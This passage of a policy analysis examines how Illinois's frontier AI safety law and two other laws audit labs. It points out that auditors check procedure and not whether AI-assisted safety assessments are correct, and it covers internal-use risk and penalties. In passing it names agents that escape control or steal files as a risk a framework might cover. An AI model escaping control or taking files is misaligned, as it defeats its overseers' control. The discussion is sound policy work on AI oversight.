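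The Illinois audit is the largest change. The law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But the developer hires the auditor, who checks compliance with the law's framework requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. An auditor could confirm that Larkfield had followed its procedure for assessing a model without finding out whether the AI-assisted assessment was right.

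None of the three laws appears to require a lab to measure how AI assistance affects its safety work. The closest provision in Illinois, in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, requires a framework to address risks from a developer's internal use of its models. A lab could reasonably include the risk that its own model's mistakes lead the lab to release a dangerous successor, but it could also write only about agents that escape control or steal files.

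A lab could go further and promise in its framework to run a planted-flaw trial every year. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could check whether it kept that promise. But this also gives labs a reason to promise little, since a lab can't be fined for skipping a trial it never promised. Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
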